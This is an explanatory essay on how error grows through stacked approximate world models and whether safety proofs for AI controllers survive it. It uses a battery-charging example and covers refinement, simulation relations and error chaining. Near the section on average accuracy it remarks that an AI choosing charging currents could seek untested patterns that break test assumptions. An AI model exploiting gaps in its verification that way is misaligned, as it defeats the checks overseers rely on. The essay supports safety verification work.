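# How error grows when approximate models are stacked, and whether safety bounds survive it

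## What a safety proof on a stack of models claims

Engineers sometimes try to prove that a safety-critical machine is safe rather than rely on tests alone. They write equations for how the machine and its surroundings change, state mathematically what must never happen, and show that the equations rule it out. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists ground robots, railway systems and an airborne collision avoidance system among the systems that engineers have verified with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

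*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes holding advanced AI systems to a similar standard. Its family of approaches, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how a system and its surroundings change, including in response to what the AI does. The *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model or, failing that, proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

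Suppose an AI system sets the charging current of a battery pack once a minute, and the cells may catch fire above a certain temperature limit. The world model predicts the temperature a minute ahead from the present temperature and the chosen current. The specification requires the predicted temperature to stay at least 5 °C below the limit, to allow for the model's errors. The verifier has to show that no sequence of currents the AI might choose breaks this requirement. The proof also protects the real pack if the pack is always less than 5 °C hotter than predicted. If it can be 6 °C hotter, the proof is still mathematically correct, but the real pack may exceed the limit and catch fire.

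### From the model to the world

A proof of this kind is only a theorem about equations. Platzer illustrates this with a model of a bouncing ball. Renaming the model's file to "car" and proving it again makes no actual car safer. The model is also inaccurate for real balls. To keep the proof simple, it assumes that the ball loses no speed when it hits the ground, and from this the prover establishes that the ball never rises above the height from which it fell. Real balls do lose speed, so a monitor that compares a real ball with the model finds a mismatch. The conclusion is still true of real balls, but the proof as it stands gives no reason to believe that it is.

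Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the step from model to world into one line. Write m for the model and x for the material that went into building it, such as training data. Write w for the real system, e for the conditions in which it runs, and u for all four together. Then, reading ⊨ as "satisfies",

(m, x) ⊨ Ĝ and u ⊨ A ⇒ (w, e) ⊨ G.

Ĝ is the abstract guarantee, a property of the model that can be proved mathematically. G is the operational guarantee, which concerns the real system. A is the assumption that connects them. For the battery, A would include a working fan, a thermometer of stated accuracy, cells no more worn than those measured, and, most importantly, a limit on how far the model's temperature can differ from the pack's. Proving Ĝ does not establish A. Li and colleagues counted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees in 104 papers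 on control, verification and run-time checking. Assumptions about models were the most common, and authors rarely stated assumptions in a precise and testable form.

How much of A anyone can check is disputed. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) accept in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that a sound proof settles whether a program meets its stated requirements in every situation the model admits. But the proof doesn't settle whether the requirements match what people want (the requirement gap) or whether the model matches the place where the program will run (the model gap). They argue that in an open, changing world, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. In one of their examples, a proof that data will survive a crash may rest on the storage device writing data out in a way that the actual device does not.

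Their argument is weaker for narrow engineering systems. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026), on the verification of small industrial controllers, contains a theorem that every state the physical device can reach is among the states its model can reach. The theorem holds only if the hardware description has the right word width (the number of bits in an integer) and input ranges, which an engineer can look up or measure. A battery pack is an intermediate case, with much more physics to model than a controller but far less than a city.

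Machine learning researchers also use the phrase "world model", usually for a trained network that predicts what will happen next. Such a network can predict well and still be useless for a proof. For example, a battery model that is accurate to a tenth of a degree on average might still be off by 8 °C on a hot afternoon when safety depends on it. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) notes that operational assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints often remain outside the model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review that draws on 163 works, likewise argues that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, because errors in observations or in the dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions.

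### Why engineers stack models

Ideally the world model would be the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues think that today's best theories are accurate enough in the domains where present AI systems operate. The obstacle is size. Around 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac remarked that physicists already knew the laws behind all of chemistry, and that the only difficulty was that these laws lead to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". *From digital hype to analogue reality* points out that a chemist mixing two substances in a laboratory typically combines on the order of 10^24 molecules.

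At the other extreme is a model small enough to verify easily, with one number for the temperature of the whole pack and a rule for updating it. Nobody should trust that rule on its own, since it may have been fitted to last year's tests in last year's weather. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract model can be easier to verify but less accurate. They suggest combining approximate models as modules of one another, in the way that science treats fluids as made of molecules, molecules as made of atoms, and atoms as made of elementary particles. Each model in such a stack is a *level*, coarser than the model below it and finer than the one above. The safety proof itself applies to the top level, which has few variables, and further proofs have to connect that level to the bottom one, which describes the physics.

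The battery has three levels, all of which advance in steps of one minute:

- Cell chemistry follows the reactions inside each cell and the heat they release. (Even this bottom level summarises an enormous number of molecules.)
- Cell temperature keeps one number per cell, and tracks heat coming in from the chemistry and going out to the neighbouring cells and the air.
- Pack temperature keeps a single number, the temperature of the hottest cell.

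Suppose the pack has a hundred cells. A verifier that sorted each cell's temperature into just ten bands would have to check 10^100 combinations at the middle level, compared with ten at the top level.

Moving up a level takes an *abstraction*, which is a coarser model with a rule for matching each of its states to states of the finer model. Here a pack temperature of 40 °C stands for every arrangement of cell temperatures in which the hottest cell is at 40 °C. The hot cell's neighbours may be cool or warm, so a minute later the hottest cell may be at any of several temperatures, and a pack model that predicts only one will be wrong for some arrangements. If the model instead predicts a range wide enough for all of them, it is a *sound over-approximation*, meaning that it allows everything the finer model can do, and possibly more. Checking it for dangers will therefore find every danger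 in the finer model, but may also produce false alarms.

Nobody has such a stack for the world at large. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists sound abstractions of physical laws among its research directions and describes them as still challenging to construct. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect the task to require an immense amount of computation, and they concede that physics would not supply everything. Somebody would still have to measure the facts about human cells that determine whether a molecule is toxic, and the condition in which each battery cell left the factory. Smaller stacks are closer to being built. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive model and, alongside it, build a symbolic abstraction to use for verification. It cites earlier work in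 which researchers learned world models with a measurable abstraction error.

### Sound bounds and vacuous ones

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. The model "anything may happen" allows every temperature at every minute, so it is a sound over-approximation of this pack and of any other. It also allows temperatures above the limit, so no verifier can use it to prove the pack safe. Dalrymple and colleagues put something very similar at the top of their ranking of world models, one place above sound abstractions of physics. This top option uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. Such a proof, where one exists, is the strongest kind. One might exist for the claim that two programs always compute the same result. None can exist for the claim that the pack stays below its temperature limit, because in some possible worlds an outside source heats it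 past that limit.

How useful a sound model is depends on how wide its answers are. An *error bound* is a proved upper limit on how far a model's answer can be from that of the system it models. With an error bound of 2 °C, a prediction of 48 °C puts the true temperature between 46 and 50 °C, so the battery's 5 °C margin is ample. With an error bound of 40 °C, the range becomes 8 to 88 °C, which is just as correct but useless. A bound so wide that it excludes nothing of interest is *vacuous*. For the battery, which must stay under its temperature limit, a bound loses its value once it reaches 5 °C.

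Under *probabilistic uncertainty*, the possibilities inside a range have probabilities. For example, the maker may have measured enough cells to say that one in a thousand releases a tenth more heat than the rest. *Nondeterministic uncertainty*, also called Knightian, is a set of possibilities without probabilities. Platzer gives two reasons for using it: either people lack the knowledge, as with what the driver of the car in front will do next, or they deliberately discard it to get a simpler model, as happens to the ninety-nine cooler cells at the battery's top level.

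Dalrymple and colleagues suggest nondeterminism for human behaviour as well. The world model specifies a set of ways a person might act, and the verifier must check the specification against all of them. This suits a person who might cover the pack's air vent with a coat at any moment, since any probability assigned to that would be a guess. However, a single far-fetched action in the set can make the proof fail.

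### Up the levels and forward in time

Error reaches the pack temperature by two routes, one of which runs up through the levels within a single minute. Suppose the chemistry model slightly underestimates the heat of a reaction. The cell model then receives too little heat and computes too low a cell temperature. The pack model inherits that error and adds its own, because it lumps together different arrangements of cells.

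Error also carries forward in time, because each minute's calculation starts from the temperature at which the last one ended, including any error in it. That error can then shrink or grow, depending on the physics. A real cell that is warmer than its model loses more heat to the air, which brings the two temperatures closer together. But unwanted side reactions also run faster in a warmer cell and release more heat, which pushes the temperatures further apart. Whichever effect is stronger acts sixty times an hour, and each step can add new error from the levels below. Unlike the number of levels, which is fixed when the stack is designed, the number of steps keeps growing for as long as the pack is in use.

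### Real error and slack

The calculation itself also widens bounds. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) explains that computing exactly which states a system can reach is typically intractable. Verifiers therefore compute a larger set that contains the true one, and the excess is slack. If the pack can never stray more than 2 °C from its model and the calculated bound is 6 °C, the bound is sound, but 4 °C of it is slack, and the proof can fail for a safe pack.

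One well-known source of slack is the wrapping effect, which *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) defines as the amplification of over-approximation errors over subsequent steps. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, the possible states fill a square with sides of length 1, and each step rotates the set of possible states by 45 degrees without stretching it. A method that stores only the lowest and highest value of each number has to enclose the tilted square in an upright one, whose sides are √2, or about 1.41. At the next step, the method rotates this larger square and encloses it in another with sides of 2. After ten steps the sides are 32 long, although the true set is still a square with sides of 1. Such boxes are quick to compute, but because of this effect they fail to give useful bounds in many cases, according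 to *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling* (2025).

The description of an uncertainty can make a bound looser before any time has passed. Estornell and colleagues study controllers that act on camera images. A slight change in the camera's angle may alter every pixel, so separate bounds on each pixel would have to be "vacuously loose" to cover it, even though the underlying uncertainty is one small angle. They instead describe how each object in the scene moves and derive the pixel bounds from that.

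Slack and real error need different remedies. To reduce slack, *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) recommends splitting the input sets into smaller pieces and choosing shapes that fit the true set more closely. Neither helps if the pack really can run 6 °C hotter than its model predicts, which requires a better model or a stronger fan. To tell which problem is present, a verifier can also compute an inner set, which contains only states the system can certainly reach. If the inner set crosses the safety limit, refining the calculation cannot make the proof succeed. If only the outer set crosses it, more computing time may still produce a proof. However, this test covers only one level at a time. A pack model that is looser than necessary can itself reach temperatures that no arrangement of cells would produce, and only a comparison with the cell level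 reveals this.

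## Choosing the relation between one level and the next

A proof that connects two neighbouring levels of a stack establishes a relation between them. Engineers can choose relations ranging from exact agreement to a good average score on test data. Stricter relations are harder to prove about physical things, but the loosest stops holding as soon as one model takes its input from another.

### Exact refinement

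A lower-level model *refines* an upper one if the upper one permits every behaviour that an observer could see in the lower one. The observations have to match exactly. Refinement is transitive, like the subset relation. If the program permits every behaviour of the machine code, and the specification permits every behaviour of the program, then the specification permits every behaviour of the machine code. A guarantee proved for the top level therefore holds unchanged at every level below, and adding levels does not reduce accuracy.

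CompCert, a compiler from C to assembly code, is a long chain built this way. It translates programs in 15 passes through 8 intermediate languages. Its developers proved each pass correct, then composed the proofs to show that whenever the compiler produces code without reporting an error, the code's observable behaviour matches or improves on one that the source program allows. Any safety property proved for the source program therefore holds for the assembly code. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert on random programs for about six CPU-years. As of early 2011, it was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find a case of wrong code.

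The chain for seL4 is longer. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) describes proofs that the kernel's specification enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability, that the C code implements the specification, and that the binary code implements the C code. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the developers completed the functional correctness proof in 2009. Over the same period, small defects did turn up in every class of unverified code: hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and the code that starts the kernel. The Foundation is reporting on its own product, but one would hope for this pattern from exact refinement, with errors appearing only where the chain has a gap.

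Two neighbouring proofs connect only if they share exactly the same middle model. The seL4 proofs assume a particular meaning for every C construct, but C is ambiguous, and Heiser points out that the ordinary compiler his team uses may implement a different meaning. So a separate tool proves that the binary code behaves as the C proof assumes the C code does. The battery could have the same problem. If one team proves its chemistry model against a cell model in which each cell has four neighbours, and another team builds its pack model on a version with six, the two proofs don't connect, even though both teams talk about "the cell model".

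A chain also preserves only what its models describe. CompCert's theorem doesn't cover execution time or memory use, so a charge controller compiled with it will compute the right current but may not do so within the minute. The seL4 proofs cannot exclude leaks through timing, because their model of the processor's instructions omits timing. Heiser's team had to analyse the kernel's worst-case execution time separately.

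Both chains stop before the physics. CompCert's ends at assembly code, before other programs assemble and link it. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes possible loopholes even above that point, in how the developers modelled the source and target languages and in how the compiler calls external algorithms. For seL4, the assumptions listed in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* cover about 340 lines of handwritten assembly on Arm processors, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, devices that write directly to memory, and hardware that works as its formal model predicts. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory voids the guarantee. The Foundation accepts that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people have to validate them by other means. For the battery, these proofs would cover the software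 up to the point where it outputs a number of amperes.

They also take a lot of work. The first proof that the C code is correct took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C, and Heiser notes that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Coverage is still incomplete. The seL4 Foundation announced that Proofcraft had finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors only in 2026, and the proofs still apply only to a single processor core.

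More money would not make exact refinement possible for the cells. Girard and Pappas (2007) explain in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* that exact relations require identical observations, which is restrictive for anything that interacts with the physical world. Under an exact relation, a cell at 40.01 °C does not match a model at 40.00 °C.

### Sound over-approximation

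The subset argument still applies to physical models if the upper model is a sound over-approximation of the lower one, because the upper model's ranges then cover whatever the cells do.

Dalrymple and colleagues define this in symbols. The finer model has a set of states X and a rule f: X → ΔX, which assigns to each state a probability distribution over next states. The coarser model has states A and a rule g: A → ΔA. The abstraction relation a: X → 𝒫A assigns to each fine state the set of coarse states that stand for it. The abstraction is sound if

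f∘a ⪯ a∘g,

where the operation to the left of ∘ comes first. On the left-hand side, the finer model takes a step and someone then summarises the result. On the right-hand side, someone summarises first and the coarser model takes the step. The sign ⪯ means that the right-hand side allows everything that the left-hand side can produce. Suppose the hottest cell is at 40 °C and a minute later the cell model has it at 41.3 °C. A sound pack model that starts at 40 °C must have 41.3 °C among its possibilities.

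Now put a third level on top, with states B, a rule h and an abstraction relation b from A to B, and suppose that this step is sound as well, so that g∘b ⪯ b∘h. Going from the bottom to the top means applying a and then b. The combined abstraction is sound because

f∘(a∘b) = (f∘a)∘b ⪯ (a∘g)∘b

= a∘(g∘b) ⪯ a∘(b∘h) = (a∘b)∘h.

The proof relies on two facts about ∘. How the operations are grouped doesn't change the result, and allowing more at one stage never removes a possibility at a later one. Both hold when each step yields a set of possible next states. They also hold for random steps, provided each step yields a set of probability distributions that includes all mixtures of its members. Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of levels.

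The result can be used for safety only if the top level also flags every dangerous state. If the top level stores temperatures in bands of 5 °C and the safety limit falls inside one of them, the verifier must treat that whole band as unsafe.

A chain of sound levels is still sound, but the ranges get wider. Suppose two cells wired in parallel share a charging current of 10 A, and each may take anything from 4 to 6 A. At the chemistry level, whatever one cell gains the other loses, so the total is always 10 A. A cell level that keeps a separate range for each cell allows both to take 4 A or both to take 6 A at once, so the pack level above it has to allow totals from 8 to 12 A. Both levels are sound, and the pack level is as tight as the cell level permits. The range is wider because the cell level dropped the link between the two currents, and no level above it can recover that link.

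Each new level therefore has to cover the impossible behaviours of the level below it as well as the real ones. No general formula predicts how much width this adds. In the example, storing one more fact at the middle level, that the two currents sum to 10 A, fixes the problem. A pack with a hundred cells has many such links, and storing them all would bring back the complexity that the abstraction was supposed to remove.

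### Approximate simulation

Engineers often already have a simplified model that gives one answer instead of a range, and want to know how far off it can be. *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) discusses a standard way of making such models, which keeps the combinations of variables that respond most to the inputs and affect the outputs most, and drops the rest. The simplified model usually behaves much like the original, but it is not a sound abstraction without a proved limit on the difference between them. The standard method also usually assumes that the system starts from zero, which is not true of a warm battery.

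Girard and Pappas relaxed the exact relations by allowing a fixed distance between the outputs. Each model has states, permitted moves between them, and an output H(x) that an observer can read, such as the temperature of the hottest cell. Let R be a relation that pairs states of model 1 with states of model 2. As *Symbolic Models and Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems* (2012) sets out the definition, R is an ε-approximate simulation relation from model 1 to model 2 if every pair (x₁, x₂) in R meets two conditions:

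- The outputs are close: d(H₁(x₁), H₂(x₂)) ≤ ε, where d measures distance.
- For every move of model 1 from x₁ to some x₁′, model 2 has a move from x₂ to some x₂′ such that (x₁′, x₂′) is again in R.

If every starting state of model 1 also has a partner in R, then model 2 can follow any run of model 1 step by step, and their outputs never differ by more than ε. This holds for runs of any length, because every move must end in another related pair, and the same argument applies from there. That requirement also makes a suitable R hard to find, since meeting it usually takes physics that pulls nearby states together.

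A safety proof allows for this error by requiring the simplified model to stay more than ε away from the unsafe set, a margin like the battery's 5 °C.

The errors of two such relations add. Suppose model 2 follows model 1 within ε, and model 3 follows model 2 within ε′. Pair x₁ with x₃ whenever some x₂ has a relation to both. By the triangle inequality,

d(H₁(x₁), H₃(x₃)) ≤ d(H₁(x₁), H₂(x₂)) + d(H₂(x₂), H₃(x₃)) ≤ ε + ε′.

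When model 1 moves, model 2 has a matching move, and model 3 has a move that matches model 2's. The new states of models 1 and 3 are again related through the new state of model 2. If the cell model follows the chemistry within 0.8 °C and the pack model follows the cell model within 1.1 °C, the pack model follows the chemistry within 1.9 °C, which is inside the battery's 5 °C margin. Ten such links at 0.8 °C each would add up to 8 °C and exceed the margin.

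The 1.1 °C bound holds for *every* run of the cell model, including the slightly wrong run that follows the chemistry, so the lower-level error isn't multiplied as it passes up. A weaker bound that covered the pack model only when it received correct cell temperatures would have to be combined with an amplification factor.

Adding the errors depends on two conditions. First, all the levels need a common output and a common way of measuring distance. If the lower proof bounds an error in watts of heat and the upper one an error in degrees, the two can't be added until someone works out how many degrees a watt can cause. Second, the inputs must match at every level, so that when the AI sets a current of 10 A, each model can run at 10 A. In *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems*, Belamfedel Alaoui, Saharsh and colleagues (2022) loosen this second condition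 by allowing the inputs to differ by up to μ, and prove that these mismatches also add along a chain. If the cell model accepts only whole amperes and the pack model only even numbers of them, rounding can change the current by up to 0.5 A at one link and 1 A at the next. When a proof assumes that the pack charges at 10 A, the real current could then be anywhere from 8.5 to 11.5 A.

The discussion so far assumes that the controller is finished before the proof begins. An engineer who designs the controller using the pack model needs a stronger relation, *alternating* simulation. For every current the controller might choose at the top, there must be a current at the level below such that, whatever the cells then do, the pack model has a matching outcome. Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues show that the errors of this relation add in the same way.

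Matching models step by step can be a stricter test than safety requires. In *Symbolic Control of δ-GAS Systems*, Girard gives an example with two models that both output 0, then 1, then either 2 or 4. In the first model, either ending is still possible when the output is 1, while in the second the ending is already fixed by then. The two models can produce the same sequences, so comparing whole sequences gives a distance of 0. But if the second model's ending is fixed at 2, it can't match the first model going to 4, so Girard's step-by-step distance is 2. The step-by-step distance is never smaller than the distance between whole sequences, so a verifier can rely on it, though the resulting bound may be looser than necessary.

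Discrete systems have distances with similar properties. *Simulation Distances* (Černý, Henzinger and Radhakrishna, 2010) defines several and shows that they satisfy the triangle inequality and that the distance between two systems doesn't increase when both run in parallel with the same third system. An engineer who has compared two versions of one component therefore doesn't have to repeat the comparison after adding another component next to both.

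The size of ε depends on the system. Tran and colleagues bound the error by adding one part due to the starting state and another due to the inputs. In their experiments, they reduced systems of around a thousand variables to tens of variables, and the bound stayed small enough to prove or disprove the safety properties they checked. Some earlier methods could not handle systems of that size, or gave bounds too wide to use. The result applies to linear systems, including ones that switch periodically between linear rules. A battery cell whose side reactions speed up as it warms is not linear, so an engineer could use this method only within a temperature range where a linear model of the cell has its own error bound.

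### Allowing a small probability of failure

Some models are close to the truth except on rare occasions, such as when a loose contact briefly heats one cell far more than its neighbours. A relation with a fixed ε has to be wide enough for that event, even if it happens once in a million minutes. Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate (2017) instead use a relation with two numbers, a distance ε and a failure probability δ. While two states are related, their outputs are within ε. At each step, it must be possible to draw both models' next states jointly, without changing either model's probabilities, so that the new states are again related with probability at least 1 − δ.

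Both numbers add along a chain. The distances add by the triangle inequality, as before. For the probabilities, we can draw the next chemistry state and the next cell state together, then draw a pack state to go with that cell state. The match between chemistry and cell fails with probability at most δ, and the match between cell and pack fails with probability at most δ′. The chance that at least one fails is therefore at most δ + δ′, whether or not the failures are independent.

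If a single number is enough, two random processes can be compared using the distance defined in *Parameterized Metatheory for Continuous Markovian Logic* (2012), which is the smallest ε at which each process approximately simulates the other. This distance also obeys the triangle inequality and is zero exactly when the two processes behave identically.

Running time weakens the guarantee more than the number of levels does, because every minute brings a new chance of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step (their ε is a probability, not a distance), a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This requires the limit to apply at each step no matter what happened before. If it is only an average over all circumstances, the lower bound is 1 − nε. With δ = δ′ = 0.001 per minute,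 the two links of the battery stack together fail with probability at most 0.002 per minute. After an hour the guarantee holds with probability at least 0.998⁶⁰, or about 89%. After a day this bound is under 6%, which is close to vacuous. Once a match has failed, the relation puts no limit on how hot the real cell may be.

### Why average accuracy does not chain

Most learned models come with none of these relations. Their developers report an average error on test data, which is informative if new cases resemble the test cases. If a model is off by 0.1 °C on average, it can be off by 5 °C or more in at most one case in fifty, because a larger share would push the average above 0.1 °C.

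Stacking two such models can destroy even this. Suppose two neighbouring cells had equal temperatures, u = v, in every test that anyone ran, and that in reality the hottest cell is 1 °C warmer a minute later. A learned pack model predicts

u + 1 + 50(u − v).

On measured temperatures the last term is zero, so the pack model's test error is zero. The learned cell model that supplies u and v is also accurate, always putting u 0.1 °C too low and v 0.1 °C too high. When the two models run together with both cells at 40 °C, the pack model receives 39.9 and 40.1 and predicts 39.9 + 1 − 10 = 30.9 °C. The real temperature is 41 °C, so the prediction is 10.1 °C too low, twice the battery's safety margin. The stack makes this error in every case, rather than in one out of fifty.

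To see where the error comes from, write z for the true cell temperatures, ẑ for the cell model's version of them, g for the pack model and G for what really happens. Then

|g(ẑ) − G(z)| ≤ |g(ẑ) − g(z)| + |g(z) − G(z)|.

Tests on measured temperatures check only |g(z) − G(z)|, which is zero here. The whole 10.1 °C error comes from |g(ẑ) − g(z)|, the change in the pack model's output when its inputs are slightly wrong. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the factor of 50 has no effect on any data in which u equals v.

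A factor of 50 is extreme, and many training methods favour smoother rules, but average accuracy alone does not rule it out. Developers can test the assembled stack from end to end, but this measures its average error only for those models and those conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that any empirical evaluation relies on the test inputs being similar enough to those in use. An AI that chooses its own charging currents can make that assumption false by finding a charging pattern that nobody tested. Developers can instead prove a limit on how much small changes in the pack model's input can change its output, which would reveal the factor of 50 in this model.

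One can define an error for learned or simplified models that does chain. Rischel and Weichwald (2021) defined one for finite causal models, which predict what happens when someone intervenes in a system. They proved that when one abstracts such a model in several stages, the errors of the stages bound the overall error.

### Combining relations in one stack

A stack can use different relations in different places. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a single system to model its engineered parts more strictly than its interactions with people. For the battery, a sensible design would use exact refinement for the controller's software, approximate simulation for the flow of heat, and a sound over-approximation for whatever a person might do to the air vent.

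Such links combine because engineers can restate a strict relation as a looser one. A relation that holds with ε = 1 °C also holds with ε = 2 °C. Exact refinement counts as approximate simulation with ε = 0 if the two levels have the same output and the upper one can match the lower one move by move. Girard's example shows that equal sequences of outputs are not enough. If every link has a move-by-move proof, engineers can convert them all to the loosest relation in the stack and add up the errors. This fails if even one link has only an average test error, because that link has no proved error bound to add. An engineer with limited time should therefore replace that link before tightening the others.

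| Relation | What engineers must prove | What composes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact refinement | The upper level permits every observable behaviour of the lower one | The guarantee itself, unchanged | Years of proof work; not feasible for continuous physics |
| Sound over-approximation | Summarising and then stepping allows everything that stepping and then summarising can produce | Soundness | Wider ranges at each level, with no general formula for how much |
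| Approximate simulation | The upper level can follow every run of the lower one within ε | Distances add: ε + ε′; so do input mismatches | A common output, matched inputs and, usually, physics that pulls nearby states together |
| Approximate simulation with a failure probability | The same, except that each step may fail with probability δ | Distances add, and so do the failure probabilities per step | A guarantee that weakens with every time step |
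| Average accuracy on test data | Nothing; developers measure it | Nothing | A new end-to-end test whenever a model or its conditions change |

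## Adding up error across levels

Engineers may have proved each level's accuracy only for correct inputs. To bound the error of the whole stack, they then also need each level's *amplification factor*, the most by which that level can multiply an error in its inputs.

### The chain formula

Level 1 is at the bottom and level n is at the top. The *own error* eₖ of level k is the largest error its answer can have when its inputs are correct. Its amplification factor Lₖ, also called the Lipschitz constant, is the smallest number for which changing the inputs by d never changes the answer by more than Lₖ·d. Eₖ is a bound on the total error in level k's answer, including error from the levels below.

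The bottom level has only its own error, so E₁ = e₁. The inputs of level 2 can be off by e₁, which changes its answer by at most L₂e₁, and the answer could be off by e₂ even with correct inputs. By the triangle inequality, the two add:

E₂ = e₂ + L₂e₁.

The same step at level 3 gives

E₃ = e₃ + L₃E₂ = e₃ + L₃e₂ + L₃L₂e₁,

and for n levels

Eₙ = eₙ + Lₙeₙ₋₁ + LₙLₙ₋₁eₙ₋₂ + … + (Lₙ⋯L₂)e₁.

Each level's own error is multiplied by the factors of all the levels above it, and the total error is the sum of these products.

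The learned pack model that predicted u + 1 + 50(u − v) has a factor of 51 + 50 = 101, because its rule equals 51u − 50v + 1 and both inputs can be wrong at once. A factor has to hold for every output the lower model might give, including temperature combinations that no real pack would produce.

For the battery, suppose the chemistry model's heat error over one minute can change a cell's temperature by 0.02 °C. The cell model can multiply incoming errors by 1.5 and adds at most 0.03 °C of its own. The pack model can multiply incoming errors by 2 and adds at most 0.05 °C.

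| Level | Own error (°C) | Factors above it | Contribution (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack temperature | 0.05 | none | 0.05 |
| Cell temperature | 0.03 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Cell chemistry | 0.02 | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | 0.06 |
| Total | | | 0.17 |

This is the error that a single minute can add, before it shrinks or grows in later minutes. The pack model is the least accurate of the three but contributes the least error. Chemistry and cell temperature contribute the most, at 0.06 °C each.

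A chemistry model ten times as accurate would cut the chemistry's contribution to 0.006 °C and the total error by about a third, to 0.116 °C, but developing it might take years of laboratory work. Even a perfect chemistry model would leave an error of 0.11 °C. The engineers could reach the same total with the existing chemistry model if they found a pack model with a factor of 1 instead of 2, because that would halve the contributions from both lower levels.

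### Factors below, at and above one

How much an extra level costs depends mostly on the factors. Take ten levels, each with an own error of 0.05 °C and the same factor L:

- With L = 0.5, the total is just under 0.1 °C. However many levels the engineers add, it never exceeds e/(1 − L), which here is 0.1 °C. The top level alone accounts for half of it.
- With L = 1, every own error counts once and the total is 0.5 °C. The error grows in proportion to the number of levels, as it does in a chain of approximate simulations.
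- With L = 2, the total is about 51 °C. Half of this comes from the bottom level, whose 0.05 °C error doubles nine times on its way up.

If each level multiplies the error from the level below by a factor well below one, effort should go into the top levels. If the factors are well above one, the bottom level must be extremely accurate, or the stack needs fewer levels.

Comparing a factor with one makes sense only if the error has the same unit before and after the factor is applied. A factor in degrees per watt becomes a thousand times larger if the error at the chemistry level is measured in kilowatts instead, but the contribution in degrees stays the same.

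The formula can also overstate the error. It multiplies the worst-case magnification at each level, but the disturbance that one level magnifies most may barely affect the next. Suppose the chemistry model slightly overestimates the heat from one cell and underestimates the heat from its neighbour by the same amount. The two errors cancel in a model of the pack's average temperature, but a bound that uses only their sizes adds them.

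### Worst-case and statistical addition

The total of 0.17 °C assumes that all three errors reach their limits in the same minute and push the temperature in the same direction. Engineers who consider this too pessimistic often use the root-sum-of-squares rule instead:

√(0.05² + 0.06² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.098 °C.

The rule follows because the variances of independent errors add, and variance is the square of the standard deviation. If three independent contributions have standard deviations of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.06 °C, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.098 °C. This is a typical error rather than a limit. If the sum has a bell-shaped distribution, it lies further than this from its average about a third of the time.

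The battery's three numbers are hard limits, and for those independence helps less than one might expect. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical multiscale quantification of material uncertainty*, use a result for this case called McDiarmid's inequality. Let dᵢ be the most by which the total can change when only error i varies, and let U be the square root of the sum of the dᵢ². If the errors are independent, the probability that the total exceeds its average by M or more is at most

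exp(−2M²/U²).

An error between −0.05 and +0.05 °C has d = 0.10, and the other two have d = 0.12, so U is about 0.197 °C. If the errors average zero, the inequality gives a probability of at most 61% for M = 0.098 °C, which is too weak for a safety guarantee. With only three levels, worst-case addition is the better choice.

The inequality becomes useful when there are many small errors. If n independent errors each contribute at most c, worst-case addition gives a total of nc. The inequality gives about 3.7c√n, which the total exceeds with a probability of at most one in a thousand. This is smaller than nc when there are at least 14 errors, and with 100 errors it is 37c instead of 100c. The inequality requires knowing only the errors' limits and average, and that they are independent.

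Independence is a lot to ask of levels in the same stack, though. The same team often builds them from the same measurements. If all three battery models use a value for the cells' heat capacity that is too high, they all predict too little warming, and their errors add up in full. In general, if each pair of contributions has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the battery's total is

√(0.0097 + 0.0192ρ) °C,

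which is 0.098 °C at ρ = 0, 0.139 °C at ρ = 0.5 and 0.17 °C at ρ = 1. In tall stacks even a weak link matters. A hundred equal contributions with standard deviation c have a total standard deviation of 10c if they are independent, but 33c if each pair has a correlation of just 0.1.

The AI's own choices can also correlate the errors. If every model underestimates heat at high currents, and the AI prefers high currents because they charge the pack faster, it will spend much of its time where the models all err in the same direction.

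A partial remedy is to treat a shared quantity as a separate input. The engineers trace the possible error in the heat capacity through all three levels, add its worst-case effect, and combine only the remaining errors statistically. This accounts for the shared assumptions they have noticed, but only worst-case addition is safe for any they have missed.

### A magnesium plate from crystal to impact

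Liu and colleagues did such a calculation for a real material. They simulated a steel ball, 1.12 cm across, hitting a magnesium plate 3.5 mm thick at 200 metres per second, too slowly to pierce it. They wanted to predict how far the back of the plate would bulge.

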